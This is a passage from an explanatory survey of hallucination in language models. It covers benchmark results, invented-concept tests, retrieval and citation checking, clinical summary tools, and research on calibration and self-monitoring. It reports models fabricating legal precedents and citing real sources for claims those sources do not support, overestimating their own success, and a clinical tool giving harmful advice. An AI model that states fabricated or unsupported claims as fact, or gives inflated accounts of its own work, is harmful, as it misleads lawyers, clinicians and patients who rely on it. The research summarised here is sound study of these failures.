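| Model | Leaderboard date | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate (wrong out of not right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
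| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | about April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

OpenAI's models improved through broader knowledge. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the share of right answers rose by 18 points and the share of wrong answers fell by 12, while the hallucination rate rose slightly. Anthropic's pattern is stranger, with right answers rising by 31 points from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1 but wrong answers falling by only 7. Abstentions and partly correct answers together fell by the other 24 points. These are net changes, so they don't show which individual answers changed category.

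The lowest hallucination rate among Anthropic's top-scoring models thus rose from 48% to 73%, while its models stated fewer falsehoods overall. The newer model may be more likely to answer when uncertain. The rise could also be a selection effect. As a model learns more, a larger share of the questions it still fails are ones where it has learned something false or confused two similar facts, so it has no reason to abstain. Mistakes in the answer key add to this effect. If 2% of the keys were wrong, they would account for about 2% of the questions Claude 4.5 Haiku failed, but about 6% of those Fable 5.1 failed. Separating these explanations would require comparing the two models question by question.

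The formula can even penalise a model for learning. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. On 100 questions, Fable 5.2's 79 right and 12 wrong answers contribute 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it learned the answer to one question on which it used to abstain, it would have 80 right and 12 wrong, and contribute 8.0 + 2.0 = 10.0. The contribution falls because the same 12 errors make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly (12 of 20 rather than 12 of 21). Turning one wrong answer into an abstention would raise the contribution to about 10.28. The index therefore rewards abstention over error, as Kalai and colleagues recommended, but their scoring rule would not lower a model's score for learning an answer.

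Among the leading models of spring 2026, the most accurate did not give the fewest wrong answers. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but it answered 37% of the questions wrongly, which left it with a net score of only 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of at most 56% and a net score of 33, so it answered no more than about 23% wrongly.

Scores from before and after August aren't perfectly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading model that month. The change moved most models' scores on the Intelligence Index by less than a point. AA-Omniscience is only one part of that index, so its own scores may have moved more, but hardly enough to explain a rise from 5 to 44.

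### What size changes

When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, it found that among open-weight models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to have higher accuracy, with Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 at the top. This makes sense, since a larger model can retain more of the rare facts in its training text, though not facts that the text never contained.

Hallucination rates did not follow size in the same way. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. General ability did not reliably predict hallucination rates either. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index of the time but badly on the net score, because they often answered when they should have abstained.

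Some of the lowest hallucination rates belong to tiny models. On the September 2026 leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about 1 billion weights, had a rate of 1%. On version 1.1, LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion, has a rate of 8%, just behind the two Gemini models. The largest models have hundreds of times as many weights. Models as small as these two can store few obscure facts, so they have presumably learned to abstain on most of the test. This supports OpenAI's argument that a small model can decline questions it can't answer.

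Comparisons between companies' models are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training data and post-training. Models from one family make a better comparison, and a benchmark of invented concepts includes several from the same family.

### Questions about things that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on 62,411 invented terms and names. They made these by recombining parts of real ones, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry" and a fake conference was called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The only right answers are that the thing doesn't exist or that the model doesn't know it. A model can't raise its score by knowing the missing fact, so the test isolates the second factor in the formula, which is how often a model answers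 when it doesn't know.

The hallucination rate here is the share of responses that do not abstain. Across six models with between 7 and 12 billion weights, it was 16.2% when the models were asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% when they were asked what it meant. The second wording presupposes that the concept exists, and models often answer as if it does. Asked about a fictitious "Delta Air train crash", Gemma 3 placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name.

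All six of those models are small, and several are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. On a subset of about a thousand invented terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash treated the term as real in 6% of responses to the direct question and 42% of responses to the question about meaning. The rates were 7% and 37% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3% and 33% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the two newer releases did not improve on this measure. Anthropic's models also accept some false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rejected 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

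The family comparisons in PhantomBench give no support to the idea that more weights will solve the problem:

| Model | Hallucination rate, meaning of an invented term | Hallucination rate, place of an invented event or other entity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion weights | 23% | 33% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 9% | 25% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 9% | 19% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 14% | 43% |
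| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 51% | 36% |

Qwen 3 improves up to 14 billion weights and then gets worse. The larger Llama model is much worse than the smaller one, but it is also a later version, so size may not be the only cause. Both families are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and Qwen's trend, which reverses at 32 billion weights, could reverse again at larger sizes. Extra reasoning has mixed effects. The reasoning models in the study hallucinated more often than most of the others, but gpt-oss-20b's rate on the meaning of invented terms was lower with a medium reasoning setting (41%) than with a low one (55%).

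A low rate here can come from general caution, as on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had the lowest rates of the six core models, but they tended to abstain more on common, real concepts too. Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses counted as abstentions and found false or invented information in 11. Qwen 3 8B, for example, correctly doubted that the Delta crash was a real event, then offered a dubious story about a train derailment near Atlanta's airport.

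People rarely ask about invented concepts such as entermolecule chemistry, but Jung and Gonen argue that the results still matter because models treat these concepts much as they treat rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for rare concepts and at 0.31 with those for common ones. This is good evidence that a model that answers questions about invented concepts instead of abstaining will do the same for rare ones. It doesn't establish that the answers about rare concepts are wrong, since the model may have learned about some of them.

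### What the laboratories report

OpenAI publishes much lower figures, from tests that look more like ordinary use. It tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access checked the answers. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports, from the system card (the safety document published with the model), that about 0.8% of claims were incorrect but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error.

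The difference comes mostly from the length of the replies. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong and errors occur independently, a reply with ten claims has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one error. A newer model in the series can also be worse than the one before it. GPT-5.1 Thinking made incorrect claims 1.5% of the time, up from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the rate then fell with GPT-5.2.

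The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a much harder test of the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The test used ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI checked whether Astra's response contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeated fewer of the reported ones. The improvement was largest when the models had to respond quickly with little reasoning.

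OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use, because it picked cases that had already gone wrong. The selection may also make Astra look better than it is. If some of the flagged replies came from Sol, the test includes questions chosen because Sol had failed them, and an equally good new model would score better just by failing on different questions. The second measure is especially prone to this problem.

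The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, but did not explain what OpenAI had counted. The figures may come from the flagged conversations or from another test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI had changed several results between versions of its launch post, and listed the hallucination figure among the most notable changes. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Variation of that size would still leave most of the eight-point fall, but it would make the 4.2% figure quite uncertain.

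### Why the rates differ so much

Astra's 4.2% and Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% can't be used to rank the two models because they measure different things. Carbon's rate is calculated only over the hard questions it failed to get right, and a model can reach a rate that low by abstaining. Carbon's 4% can be compared with Fable 5.2's 57% because both come from the same questions and formula, so that gap reflects a real difference in what the models do when they lack an answer.

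How often a model states falsehoods depends heavily on what people ask, even if its behavior doesn't change. For example, if a model gives a wrong answer 57% of the time when it doesn't know the right one, and it knows the answers to 99% of its users' everyday questions, it will answer about 0.6% of them falsely (1% × 57%). On a test as hard as AA-Omniscience, where it might not know 21% of the answers, it would answer about 12% of the questions falsely. On questions about invented concepts, which have no right answer, the rate would be 57%.

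Scaling has mostly changed the first number in that multiplication. Larger and newer models have the right answer more often, and this alone removes many falsehoods from everyday use. The second number has risen in some model lines and fallen in others, and it is below 10% in both a model with under two billion weights and one of Google's newest models. It still matters most for questions like the lawyer's, about an unusual point of tenancy law.

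## What search and retrieval fix, and what they leave

Retrieval, which finds documents and puts them in the context window before the model answers, works very well on short factual questions. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 without search got 49% of the SimpleQA questions right. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking with web search. About 3% of the test's answer key is probably wrong, so there is little room left to improve.

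The lawyer's question about tenancy law is harder. She needs a real case, an accurate account of what the court decided, and some reason to think the case helps her client. A search system has to get several steps right to give her all three.

### From question to citation

The system first decides whether to search. Some products search every time, while others leave the choice to the model, which then has to detect when its answer might be wrong. A side experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests why this is difficult. They asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as the size of a little-known painting or who wrote a paper that doesn't exist. The models abstained more often on invented paintings and papers than on real but obscure ones, where they tended to guess. Fan and colleagues suspect that a real painting leaves a few traces in the training text, enough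 to give a guess some chance of success. A model that guesses for this reason might also skip a search it needs.

Next, the model writes a query. If a legal query leaves out the country, the results may accurately describe the law of the wrong one. The model can also search for the name of a case it has invented, and the search engine will then return whichever real pages look most similar.

The search engine then ranks what it finds. Many systems turn the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the texts are about similar things. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

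similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the query's embedding and d is the passage's. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It mostly measures whether the subject matches, so an overturned judgment can rank as high as the decision that overturned it.

Few systems read everything they find. Fan and colleagues' citation checker, for example, is a retrieval system that searches up to five times for each claim and collects five candidate sources each time. It typically opens no more than two web pages and one PDF per search, then keeps the most relevant blocks of text, about 1,500 words in all. If the exception that decides the lawyer's case is on page 40 of a judgment, a system like this could easily miss it.

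SAFE, an older checker, reads even less, just the snippets that a search engine displays. On about 120 claims, its verdicts on whether the source supported the claim matched human verdicts 81.8% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the program that opens the pages. That gap is only about seven claims, but it is in the expected direction.

The model then writes its answer, drawing on the retrieved text, the conversation and its weights. It can misread a passage, add a detail from its weights, or answer even when the passages don't contain the answer. Finally, it adds citations, and it may cite a real source for a sentence that the source doesn't support.

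If each of these six steps succeeded 95% of the time and the failures were independent, all six would succeed only 74% of the time. Some of the failures wouldn't count as hallucinations. Fan and colleagues treat retrieval errors, such as a search that returns irrelevant documents, as a separate kind of failure. And if a model accurately reports a judgment that a higher court has overturned, its source supports the claim, but the lawyer would still be wrong.

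### A test that stays hard with search

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from a 2025 study of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. One asks whether a witness can testify that, the night before an alleged assault, the defendant spoke of going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Half of the research questions are based on papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half on papers with more than 1,000. All of those papers appeared by 2023, so they were probably in the models' training data.

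A second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the model's first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. Every legal, research and medical question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

A program then extracts claims from the answers, and an automatic judge looks up the cited sources. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support what the model attributes to it. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. Code rarely comes with citations, so in coding answers the judge looks for software packages that don't exist, and for imports and function calls that a real package doesn't offer. For coding, the rate is the share of responses with at least one such error. Each model's results come from up to 1,500 claims in each of the first three domains and 600 coding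 responses.

Under the strict scoring rules, a legal citation fails if any part is wrong, including the year or page number, and a claim fails if the source supports only some of it. The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking claims from ten research answers, and the judge agreed with them on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the verdicts about content. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but errors on this scale can't explain hallucination rates above 80%.

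### How much search helped

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking. They left out search for Google's models because the judge couldn't open the links that Google's search tool returned. The hallucination rates were:

| Domain | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
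| Legal cases (share of claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions (share of claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines (share of claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding (share of responses) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average of the four | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Most of the improvement was in research and medicine, where the models had done worst without search. Even with search, about three in ten of Opus 4.5's research and medical claims failed, as did about half of GPT-5.2 Thinking's.

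With search, the hallucination rate rose by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on coding. Chance could easily produce differences that small in samples of this size, so the safest reading is that search didn't help in those two cases. Search did help Opus 4.5 on legal cases, but only enough to match GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of around a third of claims.

The legal prompt may be part of the reason. It requires pinpoint citations, meaning the exact page or paragraph, and under the judge's rules each extra detail is another chance for the answer to fail. A web page that summarises the right case often won't include the page number. If so, some of the remaining legal errors are less serious than an invented precedent, though a court would still want them fixed.

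Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. How much search helps depends on the model and the search tool, so a product's "web search" label is a poor guide to how reliable its citations are.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

The lawyer's precedent was invented, but a model can also cite a real source for something it doesn't contain. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and said that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". In fact, SimpleQA required answers that would not change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would not have caught the error.

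For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report these two failures separately. The bottom row of this table is the overall hallucination rate minus the rate of false references, which gives the rate of claims with a correct reference but unsupported content.

| Share of claims, research questions | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
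| False reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Content not supported | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Correct reference, content not supported | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the false references for both models. It did very little else for GPT-5.2 Thinking, whose overall hallucination rate fell by 22.7 points, 21.7 of which came from fewer false references. With search, about half of the claims that GPT-5.2 Thinking attached to a correct reference went beyond what the source supported, compared with about a quarter for Opus 4.5.

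One cause is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open directly from the retrieved links but the models couldn't. A model might therefore find a paper's title and abstract, cite the paper correctly, and fill in the details without having read them.

Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 Thinking more often found research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap in their results. Opus 4.5 may therefore have done better because it cited pages that are easier to read, not because it read more carefully. A doctor or lawyer who needs the primary source might not consider that an advantage.

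An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, since the model may have learned a true fact elsewhere and attached the wrong source to it. The 51.6% figure therefore measures how often GPT-5.2 Thinking's citation failed to let the user confirm the claim, not how often the model misinformed the user.

Search changes what the lawyer has to check. She can expose an invented case by looking it up in a database, but she has to read the judgment to find out whether the model has misreported a real one. Fan and colleagues expect misreporting to be easier to reduce than errors about obscure facts, because a system can spend more computing time fetching and reading the documents it cites.

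### Longer conversations and more reasoning

In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the context window. To test this, they counted how many wrong references from the first turn of the research conversations reappeared in later turns. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), GPT-5.2 Thinking repeated 13%, and Opus 4.5 repeated 4%.

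Five of the seven models in this count repeated fewer than 10% of their wrong references, so repetition is probably only part of the explanation. A model could also build on an error without citing the same source again, or the follow-up questions may have been harder. In the legal domain, the model playing the user had instructions to ask something "specific and focused", and specific questions usually require rarer facts. Rerunning the later turns with the first answer corrected would help separate these explanations.

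In coding conversations, by contrast, later turns had fewer errors. These conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing a single function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

Reasoning before answering helped some models a lot. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. It hallucinated less at high effort without search than at medium effort with search. The study didn't test high effort with search, the combination a careful user would probably choose.

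For Opus 4.5, extra effort made almost no difference, with hallucination rates of 46.2%, 44.7% and 44.8% at low, medium and high. But the answers became more detailed, and the number of claims available to check rose from 1,184 at low effort to 1,454 at high. A reader checking every citation in the sample would therefore have had about 651 hallucinated claims to find instead of about 547, despite the slightly lower rate. Reasoning didn't help DeepSeek's model, which averaged 76.8% over the four domains with reasoning and 75.8% without.

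### When the document has no answer

Sometimes a search returns relevant documents that don't contain the answer, and the model should then say so. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) tests whether models invent evidence for a metric missing from the document they are asked about. The August 2026 results cover 204 questions, with long blocks of text at the beginning, middle and end of the context window. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, GLM-5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable.

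GPT-5.5's result is surprising because, on the closed-book questions of AA-Omniscience, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 86% of the time when it didn't have the right one. It seems to abstain more reliably when the answer is missing from a document than when it is missing from its weights. This may be because a model can compare a question with the text in its window but can't search its weights in the same way.

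This is encouraging for retrieval, although a missing metric is a fairly clear-cut case. A search on an unusual point of tenancy law is more likely to return cases that almost fit, such as cases about commercial leases when the client rents a flat. The model then has to notice that the match is only partial, and the many partly supported claims in HalluHard suggest that models are much worse at this.

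### Tools that read patient records

A hospital patient's file can contain hundreds of notes, so a tool that summarises it has to select which ones to use. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated one such tool, Epic's IP Insights, across seven hospitals. The tool produced 706 summaries and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

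The researchers counted errors with an automatic detector that splits each summary into small factual units. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinated, or about seven of the 60 units in an average summary. Five summaries is a small sample for validating the detector. Still, if every disagreement with the physicians was a false alarm, and false alarms were equally common in the other summaries, the true rate would be close to 9%.

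Yesil Science calls the use of so few notes cherry-picking, but the figure alone doesn't prove that, because long records contain many routine and copied notes that a good summary should ignore. The greater worry is that a hallucination rate doesn't measure whether the tool selected the right notes. A summary can be faithful to every note the tool used and still omit an allergy recorded in a note the tool skipped.

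The tool was also inconsistent in what it selected and how it worded it. When it generated a second summary of the same patient, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, though some of the differences may have been harmless.

In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians said they were comfortable relying on the output with little verification. Given seven flagged statements per summary, this looks more like too much trust, though Yesil Science treats it as a sign of distrust.

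The reported hallucination rate was much lower for a tool that advised clinicians in Kenyan primary care clinics based on what they had written in the patient's record. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 of the tool's responses and found hallucinated content in 50, or 3.4%. This is a share of responses, while the 11.79% from Bodanki and colleagues is a share of individual statements. If they had counted summaries with at least one flagged statement, their figure would probably have been far above 12%.

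The model already had the relevant notes when it made the Kenyan errors, so finding the right document wasn't the problem. In one case it read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In another, it stated that the patient had no signs of dehydration, although the note said nothing about hydration. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which would be reasonable at sea level but not in Nairobi, at about 1,800 metres. Looking up local reference values might have prevented the last error, but more searching would not have shown whether the patient was dehydrated.

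The physicians also judged that the tool made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the encounters, or 7.8%. They identified hallucinations in only 50 responses, so at least 65 of the harmful ones had no identified hallucination.

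## How well models know what they know

Few users can check every statement in a long answer, so they need to know which statements are most likely to be wrong. A model's confidence could help identify those statements. Its usefulness depends on calibration and discrimination, and a model can have either without the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration, the match between confidence and how often a model is right, is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

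ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones scores 0.5, and one that separates them completely scores 1.

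Suppose two models each get 70 out of 100 questions right. Model A always reports 70% confidence. Model B reports 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors a user finds by checking the 30 least confident answers | 9 on average | 30 |

Model A gives all 100 of its answers 70% confidence and is perfectly calibrated, since 70 of them are right. Model B also gets 70 right, but it gives those 95% confidence and the 30 wrong ones 85%, so its calibration error is 0.7 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.29. Yet only Model B's confidence figures help a user choose which answers to check, because the wrong answers all have the lower figure. A user who checks 30 of Model A's answers has to pick them at random. A developer could also fix Model B's calibration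 by replacing 95% with 100% and 85% with 0%. Relabelling can't separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same figure.

Calibration error also depends on how confidence levels are grouped into bins. If a single bin ran from 80% to 100%, Model B's average confidence would be 92% and its accuracy 70%, so its calibration error would fall to 0.22 without any change in its answers.

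AUROC has a different weakness, which is that it partly reflects how good the model is at the task. Psychologists correct for this with the ratio meta-d′/d′. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") measures how well someone tells two things apart, such as true and false statements:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A model that accepts 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones has a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ measures how well the model's confidence separates its right judgements from its wrong ones. It is the d′ that would produce that separation if the confidence reflected all the evidence behind the judgements. If this model's meta-d′ were 1.2, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ would be 0.6, meaning that its confidence reflected only some of the evidence behind its answers. A ratio above 1 means that the confidence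 reflects extra information, perhaps from a second look at the answer.

Different measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, as AUROC and the meta-d′ ratio did in a study that Liu and colleagues cite. The ratio normally requires questions with a fixed set of options, so it is hard to apply to a chatbot's free-form answers.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

All of these measures need a confidence figure for each answer. One source is the probability the model assigned to the tokens it chose. This works best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. It requires access to the probabilities, which the interfaces of several commercial models don't provide.

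In free text, the same answer can take many forms, so a model might split its probability between "two weeks" and "14 days" and look unsure when it isn't. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues add that post-training and the way software picks tokens distort the probabilities.

Users can ask any chatbot how sure it is, but the replies tend to be high and bunched together. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 2,487 exam questions, using older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The models stated confidence above 80% whether they were right or wrong, usually in multiples of five. Their token probabilities were also high, but significantly more likely to exceed 80% for right answers than for wrong ones.

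The wording of a request for a model's confidence changes the result. In a study that Liu and colleagues cite, more than 75% of confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were one of three numbers. A scale from 0 to 20 consistently improved the meta-d′ ratio. Ratios based on stated confidence ranged from about 0.62 to 0.92, while another study, which used token probabilities, found ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05. The two studies tested different models, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap.

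The probabilities a model states can also differ from its internal ones. Hu and colleagues describe models that correctly repeat that a biased coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, but assign heads a different token probability when they simulate a toss.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. Their method groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

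entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If the lawyer asked for a precedent ten times and always got the same case, the entropy would be 0. If she got five different cases twice each, it would be ln 5, or about 1.6, and she should be suspicious of the answers.

Repeated sampling takes more computing time and requires a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. It also misses errors that the model makes consistently, as did the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested. High entropy can also be a false alarm, because an ordinary point of law may have five genuine precedents and the model can give different answers that are all correct. Entropy measures uncertainty, which Hu and colleagues define as the spread over all possible answers and distinguish from confidence in one particular answer.

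A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to predict whether its answer is right. To train one, researchers record the activations for many answers and label each answer right or wrong. They need access to the model's internals and enough labelled examples, and a probe that works on one subject may fail on another.

Probes can help show whether anything inside the lawyer's chatbot marked the invented case as doubtful. But a successful probe shows only that the information is there, and the model may not use it. Liu and colleagues report that such information often fails to change what models do. In one study they cite, decisions about when to use a tool improved when the researchers' program, rather than the model, used the probe's output.

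### Predicting success and judging it afterwards

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before making its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

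To measure how overconfidence affects earnings, the researchers offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure lost $1. The model had a 50% chance of being able to do each job, so on average it would earn nothing by accepting every contract and $0.50 per contract offered by accepting only those it could complete. The results of earlier contracts stayed in the context window.

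Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve, so it had not become better at recognising which jobs it could do. By accepting fewer jobs, it made better use of the ability it already had.

All the models made roughly rational choices given the probabilities they stated, so the problem in this experiment was what psychologists call monitoring, rather than control. A model that overestimates its chances of success will accept contracts it should decline, even if it weighs the odds sensibly.

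Barkan and colleagues then tested ten models on 499 longer software repairs and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. A coding agent's growing confidence is therefore not a reliable sign of progress.

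People often judge their performance better after a task than before it. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, tested whether chatbots do the same. In one study, participants guessed what 20 rough sketches showed. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions by saying whether the true number was above or below a given figure. They estimated their scores before and after the main round and got no feedback during it. The average scores were:

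| Task | Participant | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
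| 22 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. On trivia, however, both Claude models' revised estimates were closer to their actual scores, while people's fell below the 11 that guessing would earn. In a later study with questions about an unnamed university, Haiku's estimates again improved slightly, but those of a newer Sonnet model got worse.

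People were not consistently better than the chatbots at spotting their own errors. On the sketches, their AUROC was 0.79, against 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, although Gemini's figure is based on only about 28 correct answers. On the trivia questions, people scored 0.50, no better than chance, and Sonnet scored 0.65. These were the free chatbots of 2023 to early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current products, but they do show that people can also be weak at monitoring themselves.

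### Tests that don't rely on what a model says

A model could do fairly well on all of these tests without monitoring itself. Cash and colleagues point out that a model can learn from its training text which kinds of question are difficult. It could then be less confident about an obscure treaty than about a capital city, just as a person can predict that a stranger is more likely to know the capital than the treaty.

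Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In his Delegate Game, a model has to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate whose record on earlier questions it has seen. Ackerman had already tested the model on these questions, so he could see whether it passed along the ones it tended to get wrong. He then controlled statistically for clues that an outsider could use, such as topic, length and how difficult people found the question.

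After these controls, many of the models still had some ability to choose the questions they could answer correctly, but it was weak. Across 17 model versions and four sets of questions, the partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer never exceeded about 0.3. With the spread of the model's token probabilities in place of correctness, the strongest partial correlation was nearly 0.5. This measure is a fairer test of self-monitoring, because even a model that detected its own uncertainty perfectly would choose the wrong questions if that uncertainty was misleading.

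The models sometimes followed misleading outside clues. Several handed questions with numerical answers to their teammate more often, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves, even with a strong teammate. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on a set of science questions and 8.6 on a set of factual ones.

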